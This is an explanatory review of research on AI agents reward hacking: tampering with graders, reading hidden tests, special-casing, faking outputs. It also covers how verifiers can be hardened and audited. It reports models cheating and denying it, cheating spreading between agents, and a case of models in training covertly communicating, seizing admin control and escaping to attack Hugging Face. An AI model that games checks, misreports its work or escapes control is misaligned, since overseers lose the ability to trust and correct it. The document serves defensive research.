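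File access makes tampering possible. When a model only returns text, the developer's software can run the tests on a machine that the model can't reach. An agent needs to run tests itself to find its mistakes, so developers often put the tests in its folder. Thaman (2026) points out in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that SWE-bench keeps its test files where the agent can read them.

Write-protecting the test files isn't enough if the grader runs the submitted program inside its own process, because the program can then alter the grader. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 left the test files unchanged but submitted code that made the scoring program treat any two results as equal.

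### What METR saw in 2025

METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, o3 cheated more than 43 times as often, or in about 30% of runs, and it cheated in every run of one task. METR suggests that cheating was easier on RE-Bench because o3 could read the entire scoring function. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and ran on different software.

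Misunderstanding the task explains only some of this cheating. After o3 had planned one of these cheats, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions also made little difference on one task, where o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the increase may be due to chance.

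### Current rates and what they count

The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the results, including 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The order among the agents that cheated least is uncertain, since the uncertainty interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

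Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. This covers bad shortcuts that needn't involve fooling a test. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

Thaman counts a run as an exploit if it triggers a rule in any of six categories, even if the final answer is right. Besides tampering and special-casing, the categories include reading answers from stray files and faking the output of a required step. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the submission checker, found that the checker never loaded the model, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

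The 13 models Thaman tested date from 2025 or earlier. Their exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. Every model's rate rose on harder versions of the tasks, though only to 1.2% for Opus 4.5. When Thaman chained tasks together, rates jumped once the chain reached five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data or limits hidden from the agent, so the agent can't confirm that honest work will pass.

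*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) uses a much narrower measure, which is whether an agent accessed files containing the reference solution or the tests. The researchers added a folder of these files to each of 89 command-line tasks and used software to record any access. The table shows the share of runs with at least one access under each set of prompt instructions.

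| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

An access isn't always cheating, since a search through every file in the project would also trigger the recorder. The folder's readme explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them, so the first column partly reflects curiosity. In one run without a warning, Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The accesses in the last column are harder to excuse. After being told not to read the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 reasoned that running the files might still be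 allowed. The recorder also misses any cheating that doesn't involve the folder, so the true rate of cheating could be higher or lower than the table suggests.

These differences in definition can greatly change a model's hacking rate. Roth and colleagues ran the four models other than Gemini on two more benchmarks. ImpossibleBench uses tests that contradict the instructions, so any program that passes counts as a hack, and the models hacked 78 to 100% of the tasks. On *EvilGenie* (2025), where an agent can hard-code test answers or edit the test files, the same models hacked at most 2%. The ranking also changed, as GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four in the folder experiment but the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

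The reported rate of cheating also depends on whether it is a share of all runs or only of passes. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, 22 models attempted 23 hacking challenges. They passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so cheating accounts for 37.1% of passes but 15.4% of all runs. The US standards agency NIST earlier reported a rate of 0.3% on a similar test, but as a share of all logs. In some of NIST's cases, agents found published solutions online, though only o3 and GPT-5 managed to use them.

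GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15.9% in the folder experiment and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% on Gray Swan's test, but the tests differ, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI's models improved. Comparing models on the same test is safer. On Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1% and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 4.1%.

### A few cheats in the training data

Khalifa and colleagues used the arithmetic puzzles in Countdown-Code to study how cheating starts. A model can pass by changing the target number to match an easy sum or by making the test always return True. The training reward depends on the edited files, while the researchers separately check the answer against the original puzzle.

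OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the solutions in the fine-tuning data and sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. These cheats made up 1.2% of the data, roughly 190 examples. After fine-tuning on this data and then reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated on over 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation.

The share of cheats in the training data seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after training on the full set. A second experiment used 2,000 examples, of which 100 (5%) were cheats, about half as many as in the full set. In that experiment, the model eventually cheated about 80% of the time.

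Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked better than any later remedy. After this, Qwen2.5-7B almost never cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles. The filtering requires a reliable check of the true answer, but only once, on a fixed set of examples. Two prompts that forbade the model to edit the tests during reinforcement learning also reduced cheating, but the stricter one cut honest solutions to zero.

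### Does the habit spread?

A model that learned from training to look for shortcuts in general would be a more serious problem than one that learned a single trick on one task.

Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating learned in training spread to some extent to ordinary programming. They gave the trained models HumanEval exercises with up to three visible tests and kept the rest hidden. A language model judge then checked the programs that passed the visible tests for copied test values and fixed return values. It flagged 3% of these programs from Qwen2.5-7B before this training and 38% after it. This model had cheated in training by rewriting the test file, so it wasn't simply repeating a memorised trick. The judge's agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial, so the figures are approximate.

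Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) tested whether learning to hack rewards in coding tasks leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents about reward hacking, then trained it on real coding environments that it could exploit. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that learning to hack sharply increased deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Later training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

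Anthropic reduced the spread, however, by telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. One explanation is that a model with permission to hack is still following instructions, so it doesn't learn to disregard them. But Rogero says that the method has known gaps and that the reasons it works are poorly understood. Because of the initial fine-tuning, the experiment also doesn't show how often a model would discover the hacks unaided.

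Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), groups of agents worked from a shared record of their submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions promised to accept work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem with an empty record, at a rate of 70% compared with 32%. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Developers who log failed cheats where other agents can read them may therefore be teaching those agents how to cheat.

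Other evidence suggests that cheating is not a single general habit. Llama-3.1-8B was exposed to the same 1.2% of cheats as the Qwen models but hardly ever cheated, and the benchmarks rank models differently. More capable models also don't consistently cheat more. Rogero notes that ImpossibleBench found more hacking in more capable models, except for Claude models, while *SpecBench* found less. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found far more hacking in newer models than in older ones, but not among GPT models.

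### Better aims, or better guesses about the grader?

A lower rate of exploiting the check could mean that a model is more likely to do the task even when a shortcut would go uncaught, or that it is better at predicting which shortcuts the grader will catch. Both kinds of model avoid shortcuts when they predict a careful check, so a low rate alone can't distinguish them.

Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter is more hopeful about such tests and sees them as a way to learn whether a model has "reasonable alignment in there by default". Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so the models with low scores are unlikely to have trained on them. The folder experiment also somewhat supports his view, because four of the five models stopped or nearly stopped opening the files once the prompt forbade it. But the models could also have inferred from the prohibition that someone may check.

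METR warned in 2025 that penalising cheating that a monitor detects could train a model either to stop cheating or to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It therefore advised evaluators to look more carefully if blatant cheating disappeared.

The most direct way to tell the two explanations apart is to change what a model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, did this with o3. According to Rogero, the researchers fine-tuned o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and about what the grading algorithm preferred, then tested it where the two conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader's preferences, increasingly so as its training progressed. This is good evidence that reinforcement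 learning can teach a model to try to satisfy the grader. But o3 cheated unusually often, so the result may not hold for the models that now score lowest on cheating.

Some more recent behaviour also looks like a response to the grader. Kouremetis found that stricter warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more after a warning. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a UK AI Security Institute test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

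Cheating rates have not fallen everywhere. Rogero reports that in June 2026, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on the same software tasks. The drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's scenarios is probably a real change in behaviour, since the scenarios are private and neither model could have memorised them. It is still unknown whether the drop would extend to a loophole the model had good reason to think nobody would check.

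### Running the verifier in a separate workspace

The simplest defence against tampering is to test the agent's work outside the folder where the agent wrote it, which is effective whatever the model's motives. The agent may have a copy of the tests in its folder. When it finishes, software takes only the files the agent was supposed to write and copies them to a fresh workspace with the original tests. The submitted program runs there in its own process, and a separate program compares its output with the expected results. Editing the tests in the agent's folder therefore has no effect on the result, and code like o3's can't change the comparison.

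This arrangement doesn't stop an agent from special-casing tests it has read or copying a solution it has found. Preventing those requires hidden tests and tighter limits on what the agent can open. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, use a fresh workspace for every attempt and also record which files the agent changes and reads, so they can count tampering with the evaluation separately from looking at held-out data.

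Thaman measured the combined effect of several such protections, including stricter output formats, protected evaluation files, less file access, randomised intermediate results and explicit checks of each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Of the individual measures, protecting the evaluation files reduced exploits the most, by 41.5%, followed by limiting file access, by 36.9%. The models weren't training against these protections, so the experiment doesn't show how long the protections would hold against a policy rewarded for getting round them.

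Blocking access to known answers can also lower benchmark scores. In Cursor's tests, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 91.2% to 82.0% under a stricter setup. Cursor no longer treats its own model's standard SWE-bench Pro score as reliable, because the score reflects both coding ability and access to known fixes.

### Penalties and patches

A developer who detects tampering can penalise it or remove the opportunity. Khalifa and colleagues gave honest solutions a reward of 1 and failures 0, while solutions that cheated earned 1 minus a penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought cheating below 20% while honest performance kept improving, and larger penalties worked better. The largest also reduced cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%.

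Two features of this experiment limit how far its results apply. First, every cheat in Countdown-Code requires editing a file, so comparing the files before and after catches all of them. METR's warning concerns monitors that miss some cheats, where penalizing the detected ones means the policy earns more reward by finding the others. Second, cheating still earned more reward than failing, even with the penalties. On a puzzle where every attempt either cheats or fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards therefore cancels the effect of the penalty, and the update reinforces cheating as strongly as it would without one.

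METR prefers to repair the scoring function each time a monitor finds an exploit, so that the trick stops working. A developer can do this before training by having one model attack the verifier and another repair it. Using the base-conversion task, such a loop might go like this:

1. The attacker submits a table of the tested inputs and their answers. The repairer adds randomly chosen inputs, with expected outputs from a slow program that the developer trusts.
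2. The attacker edits the test file. The repairer moves the tests to a separate workspace.
3. The attacker's program interferes with the comparison. The repairer runs that program in its own process.

After each repair, the software reruns the earlier attacks, which should now fail, and known correct programs, which should still pass. Without the correct programs, the repairer could defeat every attack with a verifier that rejects everything. The loop ends when the attacker fails a set number of times.

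The loop also needs an independent way, such as withheld tests or a person, to tell whether an attack that passes is really wrong. A verifier that withstands a weak attacker may still fail against a stronger policy. In Rajan's experiment, the newer Claude model got past the same tests more often than the older one.

Letting the policy itself act as the attacker is riskier, because each successful exploit can earn a reward before anyone repairs the flaw. Rogero describes an extreme case at OpenAI, where models in training exploited an internal software management system for over two months in 2026, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked their access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they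 broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Patching particular flaws did not stop the models because training had already reinforced the search for new ones.

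## Measuring a verifier before optimising against it

Attack-and-repair loops find particular flaws in a verifier, but a developer about to train a model against it also needs to know how much harm its remaining errors could do. The usual measure, accuracy on a fixed set of labelled outputs, is a poor guide to that harm.

One reason is that the outputs change as the policy learns. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that judged answers without a reference answer. The verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Error rates may shift in the same way as a policy improves during training, although the study didn't train a policy.

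Accuracy also counts some errors that don't affect training. GRPO compares answers to the same task, so a verifier that scores them all 0.3 too low produces the same advantages as a perfect one. A verifier does harm when it ranks a worse answer above a better one. Gupta and Joshi describe a learned verifier, xVerify, that judged answers far more accurately than a rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In another study, a checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better policies. Large differences in accuracy still matter. Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made one policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

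### Selection error

Selection error measures ranking directly, as the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two outputs, with a tie counted as half an error. Here are three invented pairs.

| Pair | True rewards | Verifier's scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.60 and 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.80 and 0.40 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.72 and 0.78 | 1 |

The selection error is 1.5/3, or 0.5, no better than choosing at random. In pair A, the verifier underrates both outputs by 0.30 and still ranks them correctly. In pair C, it is off by only 0.08 on each, but this is enough to reverse their order.

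When answers are either right or wrong, selection error is 1 minus the area under the ROC curve. For a pass-or-fail verifier, it equals (1 − J)/2, so the invented base-conversion verifier, with a J of 0.7, has a selection error of 0.15. Selection error can be low even when the verifier makes errors among the few top-scoring answers, and the area under the curve has the same limitation.

Some ranking errors also matter more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simple model in which training raises an output's log-odds at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer worth 0.5 on 60% of attempts, an excellent answer worth 1 on 5%, and worthless answers otherwise, for an average reward of 0.35. The rate is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 for the mediocre answer and 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.03 for the excellent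 one, so training at first mainly reinforces the mediocre answer. If the verifier wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average drops to 0.05 and the rates become −0.03 and +0.05, so training now reinforces the excellent answer instead.

Shang and colleagues also prove that wrong rewards for outputs the policy almost never produces have a negligible effect. But the proof covers a fixed length of training, and the longer the training, the rarer those outputs must be, so it doesn't rule out the policy slowly discovering a rare trigger for wrong rewards. Their measure that weights ranking errors by their likely harm to a particular policy usually predicted performance after training better than plain ranking accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

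### An experiment with a known true reward

To test whether selection error predicts harm, researchers need the true reward of every output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses a task where software can calculate it. A model explains in a few sentences why an access policy, which is a list of rules, allowed or blocked an AI agent's request, such as sending an email. The model sees the request, the rules and the decision. The decision depends on ten features, including the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains passwords.

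A good explanation cites the features that settled the decision and no others. A minimal reason is a set of features that fixes the decision whatever the other features are, and that would no longer do so if any feature were removed. Software can find every minimal reason because there are only 124,416 possible requests. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall is the highest share of features that the explanation cites from any single minimal reason. The true reward is the F1 score of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision.

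One explanation of a blocked email, for example, cited eight features, including the sender's role and two earlier violations. Only three of the eight mattered, so its precision was 0.375. Its recall was 1, so its true reward was 2 × 0.375 / 1.375, or 0.55.

The researchers built seven degraded verifiers, each with a different fault. Before training, they tested most of them on short texts with known citations, including explanations that were accurate, incomplete or padded with every feature. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, against each verifier for 150 steps, starting from a true reward of 0.731. In the table, a positive average error means that the verifier overrates explanations. Where two final rewards are listed, they come from separate runs.

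| Verifier used as reward | Selection error | Average error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency: do the cited features fix the decision? | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only: are the features that matter cited? | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only: is the stated decision right? | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise: misreads each feature with a 15% chance | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
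| Coarse: confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale: one rule is missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The researchers calculated these audit figures from the training policies, after this first set of runs but before the replication. The original audit used a fixed policy and gave similar figures, 0.208 for the sufficiency verifier and 0.504 for the outcome-only verifier.

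The first of training's four outcomes was hacking. An explanation that cites every feature always satisfies the sufficiency verifier, and the policy learned to pad its explanations with extra features. On 96 explanations for policies not used in training, the verifier's average score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. During training, the number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 but the explanations became slightly shorter, so monitoring only length would have missed the change. The recall-only verifier led to the same padding.

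Learning stopped with the outcome-only verifier. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all the answers in a group usually got the same reward, and the policy received no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps.

Noise weakened the signal without giving the policy an error it could learn to exploit. At 15%, noise did about as much damage as the sufficiency verifier but was easier to notice, because the noisy verifier's average score at the end of training was below the true reward, while the sufficiency verifier's was almost perfect.

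The coarse, stale and language model verifiers did little or no harm because they ranked most explanations correctly. At the first training step, the judge scored explanations well above their true reward, and the researchers informally expected the policy to hack it. The audit instead found that the judge had a low selection error and tended to underrate explanations. The training result matched the audit, though in only one run.

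Distinguishing these outcomes requires the direction of the average error as well as the selection error, which was almost identical for the recall-only verifier and the 15% noise. Verifiers that overrated explanations and often ranked them wrongly either led to hacking or stopped the learning. A short pilot run can distinguish those two by measuring how often the rewards within a group are equal.

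The researchers fitted a formula to the 13 runs with degraded verifiers:

loss of true reward ≈ β × s × u,

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps on which a group's rewards differed. The coefficient β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate and 0.77 for those that underrate. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, close to the measured loss of 0.204, but that run was part of the data behind the fit.

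They then repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, and added a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. As before, the sufficiency verifier lowered the true reward compared with training on the exact reward. It did so in all ten comparisons, and by more than two standard errors in seven. It again did more damage than the stale verifier, and β was again larger for verifiers that overrate than for those that underrate. But the loss was smaller, between 0.02 and 0.10 compared with about 0.22 originally, and both values of β were less than a third of the earlier ones. The researchers ruled out three technical explanations for the difference but did not find the cause.

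The models in the study had at most about four billion parameters, and the tasks were all of the same kind. The researchers also tried training on 14 real access policies, but those tasks were so easy that any damage was too small to measure. The audit depended on choosing the right test texts. It exposed the sufficiency verifier's weakness because some of the texts were padded, and a developer working on another task would have to work out what kind of text would expose a weakness there.

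### Audits of real test suites

For most tasks nobody can calculate the true reward, so auditors look for outputs that pass a check and then try to show that those outputs are wrong. It is easy to make mistakes in doing this. Rajan first counted 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (28.6%) where a wrong patch passed. On three of them, the only patches that passed turned out to be equivalent to the reference fix, so the current version gives 11 tasks (22.4%). Gupta and Joshi still cite the older figure.

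Adding tests can create the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block the bad patches, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. One such test required a function to decode HTML symbols, although the function is meant to encode them. In one experiment, a judge that read the tests without running them rated seven of eight weak tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. A new test should therefore pass on the reference patch and fail on the bad patch before anyone relies on it.

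An attack shows what a check allows, which may be far from what models usually do. On DeepSWE 1.1, a newer coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found a way to pass 9 of 112 tasks with a wrong patch. Among 1,344 passing patches that leading models submitted without being told to cheat, Rajan confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. Both counts are lower bounds, and language models made all the judgments. A policy in training may start near the lower rate and move towards the attacker's if the reward favours exploiting the check.

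*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared an audit done before training with what happened in training, and fixed its main tests and criteria in advance. For the audit, the researcher sampled 16 programs per task from each model before training and, among those that passed the original tests, recorded the share that failed extra tests. The audit predicted well where training would reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80 in the main experiment. On tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would have removed about half of the false positives.

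A review of all 2,821 apparent false positives in the main experiment confirmed that 47.6% were wrong programs. The rest had other causes, including extra tests that rejected correct code or used inputs the task didn't allow.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but accuracy on other problems fell only slightly. The upper 95% bound on that loss was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit that the researcher had set beforehand. The weak tests therefore did little or no damage to what the policy learned with these models and tasks.

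This is consistent with the collapses caused by planted triggers and weak judges. In those cases, one trick passed on almost every task, whereas each of these wrong programs passed because of a gap in a single exercise's tests. An audit should therefore record how many errors the verifier accepted and whether one trick explains many of them.

The policy also had many correct solutions to learn from. On tasks where the audit found no false positives, 98.8% of the groups with both passing and failing programs contained at least one correct solution. The figure was 14.9% on tasks where every passing program in the audit was a false positive, but those tasks were a minority. Accuracy on other problems improved with either set of tests.

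Longer runs with two of the study's three small models showed no increase in false positives over 800 steps, although the test on one model could have missed a moderate increase. A stronger policy might still learn a trick that works across tasks, such as recognising the test inputs.

### Fuzzing a verifier

Fuzzing means running a program on many unusual or malformed inputs to find the ones it handles badly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this to verifiers before a model is trained against them. The procedure takes tasks with known answers, alters the responses in set ways, and records whether each altered response is still right. It then runs every response through the candidate verifier and a stricter one, and logs both verdicts. The most useful cases are those that the candidate accepts and the stricter verifier rejects. A developer fixes the causes and repeats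 the test with new kinds of alteration.

Suppose the right answer is 12 and a response reads "I first got 12, but the final answer is 15." A verifier that takes the first number it finds will accept this response. In Ray's experiments, a deliberately faulty verifier of this kind accepted 100 of 120 wrong mathematics responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut the number accepted to 28, and a stricter numerical comparison removed the rest. A check for contradictory final answers made no difference. Because Ray planted the faults, these rates don't describe real verifiers, but they show how fuzzing identifies which repairs reduce false acceptances.

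The stricter of two verifiers isn't always right. Ray also tested math-verify, a widely used answer checker, and it accepted 10 of 60 responses labelled wrong in the experiment. All ten contained the right value without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the task's rules.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoids this problem by making only changes whose effect on the meaning is certain, so no person or second model has to judge the result. Adding a full stop or a line break to a correct answer leaves it correct, so rejecting the new version is a false negative. Adding 1 to the answer makes it wrong, so accepting it is a false positive.

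Four answer checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten correct answers. Two of them used the same library, math-verify, with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. With the library's default settings, 93% of the errors came from spaces, line breaks and punctuation, which are easy to fix. Real models don't produce these rewrites equally often, so the checkers' error rates in training would be different.

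Another of the checkers had a fault that its average error rate hid. It allowed a tolerance of one part in 10,000, which treats 10,001 as equal to 10,000. It therefore rejected every answer that was off by one when the right answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the right answer was 10,000 or more. Its overall false positive rate on off-by-one answers was 16%, but the rate would be 100% for a policy working only on problems with answers of 10,000 or more.

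Xin recommends reporting coverage, the share of inputs on which a verifier returns any verdict, alongside accuracy. The checker with the loose tolerance returned a verdict on 87.3% of the rewritten correct answers and was right every time, so all of its failures were crashes or parsing errors. Without coverage, a verifier that can't parse wrong answers can look perfect. When Ray gave a standard JSON validator 80 faulty tool calls, it accepted none of them, but only because it couldn't parse any of the text.

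Fuzzing also works on scientific results. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 tasks and corrupted them in known ways, such as scaling values, shuffling rows or replacing numbers with invalid entries. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only each table's number of rows and smallest value, so it gave full reward when the positions of the best results were missing. Language models that attacked the benchmark had not found a way past any of the five. It is still worth combining fuzzing with attacks, because attacks find shortcuts that a list of corruptions would not include.

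### What to record during training

Testing a verifier before optimising against it can't cover outputs the policy hasn't learned to write yet. In their reporting protocol, Gupta and Joshi recommend recording an independent, more reliable reward alongside the one used in training. Where no automatic check is reliable enough, a developer can audit a random sample of accepted outputs. A sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error if 5% of accepted outputs are wrong, but the same chance requires a sample of about 300 if only 1% are wrong.

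The sample should be fresh each time. Moya and colleagues simulated using a fixed set of audited errors to correct training, and the policy ended up hacking more when the set covered less of its initial hacking. A fixed set can also miss a trick the policy starts using later. If the developer uses the independent check to choose which version of the policy to keep, that check comes under selection pressure too, so the final evaluation needs another source.

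Gupta and Joshi also recommend measuring the verifier's false positive and false negative rates, with their uncertainty, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. This requires auditing rejected outputs as well as accepted ones. The record should include the verifier's version, settings and coverage, because two configurations of the same checker can define different rewards. It should also give results for the best and final versions of the policy, with one attempt per problem and with many, because average accuracy can rise while the range of problems the policy can solve shrinks.

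A single training run can be misleading. In the replication of *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, training with the outcome-only verifier lowered true reward by 0.019 with one random seed and by 0.094 with another. The second drop was as large as the one from training with the sufficiency verifier.

Results can also depend on the model and its earlier training. The sufficiency verifier did no measurable harm to Phi-3.5-mini at first, but after longer fine-tuning on example explanations the same model lost 0.087. Most research provides little evidence about such differences, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.
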